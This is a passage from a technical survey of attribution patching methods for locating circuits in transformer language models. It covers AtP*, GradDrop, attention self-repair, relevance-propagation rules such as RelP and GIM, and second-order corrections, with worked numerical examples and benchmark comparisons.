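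In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. When both scores are 0, the slope is 0.25, so raising the first score to 6 has an estimated effect of 1.5 but a true effect of 0.50. Exact patching of the components with the largest estimated effects would reveal this error but not the first one.

*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes how the same flatness slows training. When one attention weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, every derivative of the softmax approaches 0.

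### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, looked for large effects that attribution patching misses. They patched every query, key, value and head output in the language model Pythia-12B on two prompts, one asking which country Barcelona is in and the other asking the same of Beijing. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed an attention weight substantially, as expected from saturation.

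Their improved method, AtP\*, calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Write $g_k=\partial M/\partial A_k$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to an attention weight. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its queries and keys.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save its queries, keys and attention weights, and run one backward pass to get $g_k$ for every weight.
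3. For each query, combine its corrupted version with the clean keys, apply the softmax, and subtract the clean weights.
4. For each key, put its corrupted version among the otherwise clean keys, and find the change in the weights of every query that can attend to it.
5. Multiply each change in a weight by its gradient and add up the products.

Step 4 would be slow if done directly. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, each of the $T$ keys affects up to $T$ queries, and each query has up to $T$ weights, so the work grows as $T^3$. Kramár and colleagues reduce it to $T^2$ by using the fact that a new key at position $t$ changes only one score per query. The other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight $A_t'$ determines all the rest. This new weight is

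$$A_t'=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{A_t}{1-A_t}+\Delta s_t\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the score. The query's contribution to the estimate is then

$$\frac{A_t'-A_t}{1-A_t}\Big(g_t-\sum_kA_kg_k\Big).$$

The ordinary linear estimate uses $A_t\,\Delta s_t$ instead of the fraction. For the head with scores 6 and 0, $A_t\,\Delta s_t$ is about −6 and the fraction is −201. If the metric is the head's output, the term in brackets is 0.0025, and the corrected estimate exactly equals the true effect, −0.50.

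Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction removes the error from the softmax that a query or key feeds directly, but not the error from later layers. An earlier component that acts through a saturated head still gets the ordinary gradient. Kramár and colleagues outline a version for edges that recomputes the softmax for connections into queries and keys. For connections into neurons, it likewise uses a linear approximation up to the neuron's input, then calculates the activation exactly.

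### Cancellation

Attribution patching can also miss a component when its effects along different routes nearly cancel. A component affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that take this as input. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

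Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, and each time set the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This removes every route through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the linear estimate without layer $\ell$, the score is

$$\frac1{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^L|\hat I_\ell|.$$

Suppose the component above is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes only through layer 8. Blocking layer 3 also blocks the component, so the estimate is 0. Blocking layer 8 leaves only the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.01. The score is $(1.00+10\times0.01)/11=0.10$, ten times the original estimate.

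The score equals the true effect only by coincidence. In a 24-layer model with the same routes, it would be 0.053. GradDrop scores are therefore better for ranking components than for measuring their effects, and they have no sign. For a component with only a direct effect, the score is the absolute value of the ordinary estimate, because dividing by $L-1$ compensates for the pass that blocks the component's own layer.

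A score can't fall far below the size of the original estimate. If the component acts through only $m$ later layers, at least $L-m-1$ of the passes leave the estimate unchanged, so the score is at least $(L-m-1)/(L-1)$ times the estimate's size. The score can be much larger than the estimate only when effects along different routes largely cancel.

To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for each of the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop had helped most. A ratio well above 1 means other routes cancel most of the direct effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between its indirect routes.

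GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes, or about half that much computation if one reuses intermediate results, while attribution patching needs only one backward pass in total.

### Finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the $K$ largest true effects. This count includes the passes used to compute the estimates and to patch components exactly, from the highest estimate down, until all $K$ have been checked. An inflated estimate adds only one unnecessary pass, but an estimate that is far too small for one of the $K$ components can add thousands, because all the components ranked above it are patched first.

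They tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Besides the city prompts, they used a version of the name task, a random pair of text excerpts, a set of 120 name prompts, and a set of 100 prompts where the model must choose between "a" and "an". The alternatives to attribution patching were:

- patching single components in random order;
- patching random sets of components, and scoring each component by the difference in average effect between sets with and without it;
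- patching fixed blocks of components, then searching the blocks with the largest effects;
- doing the same with blocks nested inside larger blocks.

Attribution patching found the largest effects with much less compute than any of these alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it further. AtP\* did much better when it had to find only 90% of the largest effects than when it had to find all of them, so it misses only a small minority. Both methods were only somewhat less effective on the random pair of excerpts, which suggests they don't depend on carefully matched prompts.

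The query and key correction helped both on single prompt pairs and on sets of prompts. GradDrop helped less on sets, because cancellation depends on the particular prompt, and a component's effect often shows up on other prompts in the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, the query and key correction alone for attention over many prompts, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

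These tests measured whether the methods rank the largest effects highly, not how accurately they estimate the sizes of those effects. The results are for patching corrupted activations into the clean run. In the opposite direction, AtP\* did noticeably worse on the name prompts, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation.

### A bound on what remains

Even with both corrections, a large effect may go unnoticed, and checking every component isn't always possible. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Instead of checking them all, Kramár and colleagues estimate how large a missed effect could be.

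The AtP\* paper sets aside the components with the highest AtP\* scores and patches random sets of the rest, including each component with a small probability $p$. For each remaining component $n$, it compares the average effect of the sets that contain $n$ with the average effect of those that don't. It then uses a Welch $t$-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to test the hypothesis that the effect of $n$ is at least a chosen threshold $\theta$.

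If the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining component, they conclude that none has an effect as large as $\theta$. This conclusion is wrong only if the test rejects the hypothesis for a component that has such an effect, so the largest of the $p$-values gives the overall significance level. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which the test rejects the hypothesis for every remaining component at the chosen confidence.

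They tried this on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. In one example with a large missed effect, the bound fell to roughly the size of that effect after a moderate number of samples. In another example without one, the bound kept falling as they added samples. With many prompts, the procedure takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair, because each sample can use a different pair.

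The method assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. If they interact in pairs, the expected difference between the two averages is

$$I(n)+p\sum_{n'\ne n}\sigma_{nn'},$$

where $I(n)$ is the effect of patching $n$ alone and $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the extra effect of patching $n$ and $n'$ together. Kramár and colleagues used $p=0.01$ or $0.03$ for their random sets, which keeps the interaction term small. But a small $p$ also makes the method nearly blind to redundancy. If two components have no effect separately and an effect of 1 together, each gets an expected difference of only 0.01 or 0.03.

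### Later comparisons

Two later studies found smaller benefits from AtP\*, though neither fully tests it. Zhang and Wang patched attention-head outputs in Pythia-410M on 20 prompts and found errors of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for their own second-order correction. However, the query and key correction in AtP\* doesn't change the estimated effects of head outputs. Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP\* because there was no official code, and they describe both of its parts differently from the original. They say the query and key correction linearizes the softmax, which the original recomputes exactly, and that GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes. They also list AtP\* as needing the same amount of computation as attribution patching, although GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer.

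Whatever the implementation, AtP\* can't correct the error from later layers, which Zhang and Wang consider the largest part.

To correct estimates with a few exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues used AtP\* to choose which MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B to patch exactly. On the name task, patching 256 neurons per layer left an error of 1.286% of the summed true effects and took 3.46 seconds per layer. Choosing the neurons by ordinary attribution patching left an error of 1.292% and took 2.61 seconds per layer. The differences in error were similarly small on factual recall and subject-verb agreement.

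This tests only GradDrop, because the query and key correction doesn't apply to neurons. GradDrop had little room to improve the results here, since ordinary attribution patching already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in each layer. Kramár and colleagues also chose a target other than total error. Correcting the rank of one badly ranked neuron can matter a great deal when searching for a circuit but hardly change the total error over 14,336 neurons.

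### Attention self-repair

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help if the true effect of changing one score is small. Suppose a head's weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first position, the softmax moves that position's weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second position has no effect either. If we remove both, all the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0.

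Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) named this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They compare it to Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would be fatal. Preventing one soldier from firing would not save the prisoner, so testing each soldier alone would suggest that neither caused the death.

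The softmax Jacobian shows what happens to the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the metric with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j}=A_j\Big(g_j-\sum_kA_kg_k\Big)=A_j\sum_{k\ne j}A_k(g_j-g_k).$$

The second step uses $g_j=\sum_kA_kg_j$, which holds because the weights sum to 1. Moving weight from position $k$ to position $j$ affects the metric only if the metric responds differently to the two weights, and the gradient adds up these differences. In the example, the first two positions have the same $g$ and the third has no weight, so the gradient is zero for every score.

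Edin and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and call a position significant if its weight is above it. Assume that $g_k$ is the same for all significant positions, which holds, for example, if their values are identical. Then for every significant position $j$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j}\right|\le\epsilon\,A_j\sum_{k:\,A_k\le\epsilon}|g_j-g_k|.$$

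The proof splits the sum of differences into two parts. Terms for significant positions are zero by assumption, and each remaining term has a weight of at most $\epsilon$. The gradient with respect to the score therefore approaches zero as $\epsilon$ does, even if the gradient $g_j$ with respect to the weight is large. In a real model, the values are only similar, so the gradient is small but not zero.

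### Where exact patching fails too

We can compare self-repair with saturation directly if we use scores of 6 instead of weights of exactly zero. The metric in the table is the head's output.

| Values | Scores before | Scores after | True effect | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 6, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 0 | −0.0012 | −0.0037 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.332 | −0.0074 |
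| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 0.331 | 0.667 |

In the saturated head with two positions, changing one score has a large effect, which exact patching detects but the gradient misses. In the head with two identical values, lowering one score has almost no effect, so that score looks unimportant even under exact patching. The two scores' influence shows only when both are lowered. The linear estimate is also too small for this joint change, because the first two positions together hold nearly all the weight and are saturated relative to the third.

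Exact patching can detect the influence if one replaces the query, but it finds almost nothing if one replaces the keys one at a time. Each key controls the score of only one position, while a query controls all the scores at its position, so patching the query can lower both scores at once and produce the full −0.332. The AtP\* correction would also find this effect, because it recomputes the softmax with the new query.

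The direction of patching also matters. In a corrupted run where all scores are 0, raising either of the first two to 6 changes the output by 0.331, nearly the whole joint effect. The two positions behave like the OR gate described earlier, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves in general that patching corrupted activations into a clean run can't recover complete OR gates.

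Self-repair inside a softmax can be more complete than self-repair by backup heads, which are later heads that take over. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup heads usually replace only part of a lost effect, about 70% in one study, and the remaining 30% is often large enough to detect. In the three-position example, half of the joint effect is 0.166, but lowering one score alone produces less than 1% of that.

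To test whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues searched the most important 1% of attention weights for groups of positions with weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $g$. They found such groups in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores in a group together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. This supports the mechanism, but the counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose only to collect examples. The counts also don't show how often self-repair hides a component that matters for a particular task.

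Edin and colleagues changed the backward pass so that it approximates the joint effect. They acknowledge that this is the right quantity only when an upstream change affects both scores. If the change affects only one, its effect on the output really is small, and estimating the joint effect exaggerates it. For components in early layers, it is hard to know in advance which later scores will change, because the number of routes to those scores grows exponentially with depth.

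## Replacing derivatives with modified backward rules

At each operation in a backward pass, the software multiplies the incoming row of numbers by that operation's Jacobian. A researcher can replace that Jacobian with a different matrix and leave the rest of the pass unchanged. Several attribution methods do this to correct known errors in the linear estimate. They need about as much computation as attribution patching, but they don't compute the true gradient, so Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee that their estimates become accurate as the displacement shrinks.

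### Double counting and rescaling

A linear estimate can count an effect twice when a network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, one number, $X=3$, determines both a query and a key. The query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is $4\times15+12\times5=120$, so the linear estimate of the decrease is $3\times120=360$. The estimate is twice the true decrease because each term in the gradient is calculated with one factor held fixed, and so each contributes the full 180.

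The obvious correction is to divide the gradient by two, but how well this works depends on the displacement. Since the product is $20X^2$, we can check other replacements:

| Replacement for $X=3$ | True fall | Linear estimate | Half the linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 11.8 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |

Halving the estimate makes it exact when the original value is replaced with zero. For a small change, the estimate is already nearly right, so halving it makes it about half of what it should be. In this example, halving gives a smaller error only if the replacement is below 1.5, half the original value.

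Normalization can make linear estimates too small. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and amplifies whatever remains. Suppose one component writes $(3,0)$, another writes $(0,4)$, normalization divides by the length of the sum, and the metric adds up the two entries. The length is 5 and the metric is $0.6+0.8=1.4$. Removing the first component raises the second one's contribution from 0.8 to 1, so the metric falls to 1 and the true effect is −0.4. The linear estimate is −0.096. An estimate that holds the length at 5 gives −0.6, because it subtracts the first component's contribution and leaves the second one's unchanged.

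Neither estimate is exact here, but the one that holds the length constant is exact if the stream has the same length before and after the replacement. In the earlier calculation, where the two final streams had equal length and were 60 degrees apart, the linear estimate was three quarters of the true effect. With the length held constant, it equals the true effect.

### Ratios in place of slopes

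The modified rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to score the pixels of an image. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads. LRP passes the model's output backwards, dividing each unit's score among its inputs. Its guiding principle is conservation: the scores in every layer sum to the same total.

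In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=x_iW_{ij}$ to unit $j$ and receives a proportional share of that unit's score $R_j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_kz_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\sum_kz_{kj}\right)}R_j.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes implementing LRP as the input times a modified gradient, which takes a single backward pass.

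At a nonlinear operation, the true gradient generally breaks conservation. Three substitutions restore it:

| Operation | True derivative | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, $x/\sigma$ | $1/\sigma$, plus a term for the change in $\sigma$ | $1/\sigma$ |
| Activation function, $g(z)$ | $g'(z)$ | $g(z)/z$ |
| Product, $pq$ | $q$ for $p$, and $p$ for $q$ | $q/2$ for $p$, and $p/2$ for $q$ |

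In each case the inputs times their coefficients now sum to the output. This fixes both problems with gradient-times-input, whose scores, by Euler's theorem, summed to twice the output for a gated MLP and to zero for a normalized stream.

The rule for activation functions replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. At $z=1$, GELU returns 0.841 and has a slope of 1.083. Reducing $z$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.841, which the ratio gives exactly and the slope overestimates. Each neuron's relevance score passes through the function unchanged, so *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule. The ratio can be wrong for small changes. At $z=-0.75$, GELU's slope is almost zero, so a slight change to the input barely changes the output, but the ratio is 0.23.

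The rules for activation functions and products are therefore best suited to setting values to zero, and the rule for normalization is best suited to replacements that keep the stream's length about the same. Patching usually moves an activation from one nonzero value to another and may change the stream's length, so whether the rules improve estimates of its effects has to be tested.

### Treatments of attention

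Attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. In 2022, Ali and colleagues held the weights constant, so all relevance passes through the values and none reaches the queries and keys. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*, early implementations of this approach applied the rules only inside attention and didn't pass relevance through the MLPs.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write its rule for passing relevance from the weights $A_j$ to the scores $s_j$ as

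$$R_{s_j}=s_j\Big(R_{A_j}-A_j\sum_kR_{A_k}\Big).$$

If we write $R_{A_j}=A_jg_j$, the right side becomes $s_jA_j(g_j-\sum_kA_kg_k)$, which is the score $s_j$ times the ordinary softmax derivative from the previous section. AttnLRP treats products differently but keeps the slope of the softmax, so it can still miss saturated and self-repairing scores.

You et al. compared both treatments with the exact effect of masking one token at a time in BERT, a 12-layer text model. They had trained the model to classify the sentiment of reviews. On short reviews, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two hardly differed, at 0.26 and 0.25. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers. These correlations are low, but integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

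Another problem with the rule for products is that the scores depend on how the software groups the multiplications. Take $x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. To test this in a network, You and colleagues trained a small image classifier with attention but no softmax and computed its matrix products in both orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, and neither correlated with the exact effects. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, so one can't regroup them this way, and the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters there.

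### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules to patching. Their method, relevance patching, computes a propagation coefficient $\rho$ for each activation with the modified backward pass and uses it in place of the gradient:

$$(a'-a)\cdot\rho.$$

They held the normalization factor constant, replaced the derivatives of activation functions with ratios, and halved the gradient at gated MLPs in models that have them. They used no special rule for attention, so they differentiated through the softmax as usual.

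RelP was tested by patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs on 100 pairs of name prompts in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with exact patching for five of those models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
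| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in every case except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated MLPs, so all of the improvement in those models comes from the rules for normalization and activation functions. The gain on the residual stream fits the calculation above, since swapping two names probably leaves the stream's length about the same.

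The gains for MLP outputs may be less general than they look. Nanda found that attribution patching worked poorly on the first MLP of GPT-2 small but well on the others, and one badly estimated layer with large scores can greatly lower a correlation computed over all layers. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that estimated every effect at twice its true size would still have a correlation of 1. RelP's results were weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how well the method works at that size.

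Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated the sparse-feature experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, though RelP needs only one backward pass.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a variant of RelP, developed at the same time as the original, that treats normalization, activation functions and gated products as RelP does but also holds the attention weights constant. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting, and it closed the remaining gap between neurons and the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs.

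Much of that result comes from the choice of units. Earlier comparisons used the entries of each MLP's output vector as the "neurons". Using the activations inside the MLP instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. The task also suits the rule of treating attention weights as constant, because changing "parent" to "parents" probably has little effect on where the heads attend. On the name task, some heads act by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name, and this rule would not attribute that effect to them.

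### GIM

Edin and colleagues combined three changes to the backward pass in a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM):

1. Hold the normalization factor at its forward-pass value.
2. Divide the gradient by two at each of three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the gated product in the MLP.
3. Recompute each softmax at a raised temperature, which means dividing the scores by $T=2$ before exponentiating, and use these flatter weights in the softmax derivative.

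GIM leaves the slopes of activation functions alone. To score edges, one uses the EAP formula with the modified gradient.

The third change addresses attention self-repair, where several attended positions have similar values and the gradient of each score is almost zero. Flattening the weights in the derivative gives positions with different values more influence, so less of the gradient cancels. For the earlier head with scores 6, 6 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, setting $T=2$ changes these weights to 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024.

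| Change | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Flattened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both large scores to 0 | −0.332 | −0.0074 | −0.142 |
| Lower one of them to 0 | −0.0012 | −0.0037 | −0.071 |

Flattening raises the estimate for the joint change from 2% to 43% of the true effect, but it makes the estimate for the single change almost 60 times too large. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature by trying values on one model and two datasets, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

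They tested how much each change contributes by scoring input tokens instead of edges. Comprehensiveness, one of their measures, is the average fraction by which the output falls as they replace tokens in order from highest score to lowest. Across their 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, leaving out the product rule lowered this measure by an average of 0.30, compared with 0.12 for the normalization rule and only 0.01 for the raised temperature. The changes also depend on one another, since adding any one of them to the ordinary gradient had a smaller and less consistent effect than leaving it out of the full method.

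Most of GIM's advantage on this measure therefore comes from the two older rules, even though self-repair was the new discovery. AttnLRP, which also halves the backward signal at products, was often close to GIM and beat it for several models and datasets. Edin and colleagues expect these findings to transfer to circuits but didn't repeat the ablation on them.

### Two scores for a circuit

The main evidence for GIM comes from the benchmark *MIB*. It covers the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions, in four models with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. For a circuit $C_k$ that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the benchmark computes the faithfulness

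$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. It then summarizes the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad\text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit–model distance (CMD), the score in the earlier table of *MIB* results, should be low. Circuits built for CPR keep the edges with the highest signed scores and leave out harmful ones. Circuits built for CMD keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

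The benchmark approximates the integrals from ten circuit sizes. The full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, has a quarter of the weight, and the circuit with half of the edges has another 40%. Random scores get a CPR of about 0.25 on most tasks, the value they would get if every smaller circuit had a faithfulness of 0.

The table gives results from Edin and colleagues for EAP, EAP-IG with blended embeddings, and GIM.

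| Model and task | CPR: EAP | EAP-IG | GIM | CMD: EAP | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
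| Average of all 11 settings | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

GIM had the highest CPR in every setting except the name task in GPT-2 small, where exact edge patching reached 2.30. On CMD, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG.

A circuit that was faithful in the usual sense, reproducing the model perfectly at every size, would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A CPR of 3.54 means that the circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, because they left out edges that work against it. GIM's lead therefore shows that it separates helpful edges from harmful ones well, and Edin and colleagues explain the result the same way. They object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly giving a harmful edge a large negative score, since the circuit then includes that edge and performs badly.

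Small differences in CMD deserve little weight because results for the same method vary between papers. For EAP on the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Edin and colleagues report a CMD of 0.15, while Zhang and Wang obtained 0.04 with the same benchmark.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that RelP is the best attribution method on *MIB*. Edin and colleagues didn't include RelP in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two is better.

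### One head or a whole circuit

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on a different problem, estimating the effect of patching one attention head. On the five heads with the largest true effects, GIM's error was significantly higher than that of plain attribution patching for 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors on that task were 31% and 20%. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%. GIM also ranked the heads less accurately. On the name task in GPT-2 small, 75% of its top five heads were among the true top five, compared with 88% for attribution patching.

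This evidence has two weaknesses. In a separate test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Those numbers are close to the median errors over all heads, so GIM may help with typical heads while doing worse on the most important ones. Zhang and Wang also describe their version of GIM as changing only the softmax derivative. If that is all it changed, they didn't test the two rules that contributed most in the ablation.

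Even so, GIM can be worse at estimating single effects and better at finding circuits, because patching changes one head at a time, while testing a circuit replaces thousands of edges together. Two attention scores that can stand in for each other are therefore likely to change together in a circuit test. In the example with two equal values, an accurate estimate for each score alone is almost zero, so a circuit built from such estimates could omit both scores and lose an effect of 0.332. GIM's estimates are far too large for either score alone, but they would keep both in the circuit.

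The BERT experiments give direct evidence that accurate estimates of the effects of removing tokens individually can be a poor guide to the effect of removing them together. Besides masking tokens one at a time, You and colleagues removed them cumulatively in order of their scores, starting with either the least or the most relevant. A larger gap between the two results means a better ranking. On the longer reviews, the gap was 3.14 when tokens were ranked by their exact individual effects, 6.36 with AttnLRP and 6.75 with the version that holds attention weights constant, although the scores from these last two methods had correlations no higher than 0.26 with the exact effects.

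Halving every score would introduce an error of about 50% into exact estimates in one test, but it would not change the circuit found in the other. GIM's product rule, however, reduces scores by different amounts. If a head acts only through the values of one later head, only one factor of the product changes, so the ordinary gradient at that product is already right and GIM halves it. The score for a route through two such products falls by three quarters, while the score for a direct route to the output stays the same. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

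## Second-order terms and corrections from exact measurements

Modified backward rules multiply gradients by fixed factors, which suit some displacements but not others. Other methods estimate the error for the specific displacement. Some add the second-order Taylor term, while others patch a few components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to correct the rest.

### The Hessian-vector product

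For one residual-stream vector in GPT-2 small, the Hessian $H$ has 589,824 entries. The second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ needs only the 768 entries of $H\delta$, the Hessian-vector product (HVP). To compute them, write $g(a)=\nabla M(a)$ and treat $\delta$ as a constant. Then $g(a)\cdot\delta$ is a single number, and its derivative with respect to $a_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\sum_j g_j(a)\,\delta_j=\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j=(H\delta)_i.$$

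A backward pass from $g\cdot\delta$ therefore gives $H\delta$, just as a backward pass from $M$ gives the gradient. The procedure is:

1. Run the model and compute $M$.
2. Run a backward pass to get $g$, and keep a record of its operations so that the software can differentiate $g$ in turn.
3. Compute $g\cdot\delta$ and run a second backward pass from it to get $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, halve it and add it to the linear estimate.

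We can check this on the function $f=\ln x_1+x_1x_2-\sin x_2$ from the first section, for the displacement $(2,2)$ from $(2,5)$. Here $g\cdot\delta=2(1/x_1+x_2)+2(x_1-\cos x_2)$. Its derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $(2,5)$ are 1.5 and 0.082. Their dot product with $(2,2)$ is 3.164, and half of that is 1.582, which matches the second-order term in the earlier table.

### Several short steps

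A second-order term can overcorrect when the displacement is large. When the sigmoid's input moves from 1 to 5, its output rises by 0.262. The first-order estimate of this rise is 0.786, and adding the second-order term lowers it to 0.060. The corrected estimate is too low because it is calculated as if the slope kept falling at its initial rate. At that rate the slope would turn negative after about 2.2 units, but a sigmoid's slope is always positive.

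Adding the third-order term changes the estimate to −0.317, which has the wrong sign. The sigmoid's Taylor series at 1 converges only for displacements shorter than about 3.3, so for a displacement of 4 the estimates don't converge to the right value as more terms are added.

Zhang and Wang instead divide the displacement into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and HVP at the start of each:

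$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=1}^K\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

With two steps on the sigmoid, the estimate is 0.2115 for the step from 1 to 3 and 0.0086 for the step from 3 to 5, which add up to 0.220.

The true effects of the steps sum to $\Delta$, so the total error is the sum of the step errors. Each step has length $\|\delta\|/K$, so by the cubic bound from the section on errors, its error is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^3)$. The total error over $K$ steps is therefore at most $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, and doubling $K$ divides this bound by four.

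Integrated gradients can reach the same rate without second derivatives by taking one gradient at the midpoint of each step. The linear part of the gradient's change then cancels between the two halves of the step, and the error bound is $L\|\delta\|^3/(24K^2)$. The table compares the two methods on the sigmoid.

| Steps | Second-order estimate | Error | Estimate from midpoint gradients | Error |
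|---|---|---|---|---|
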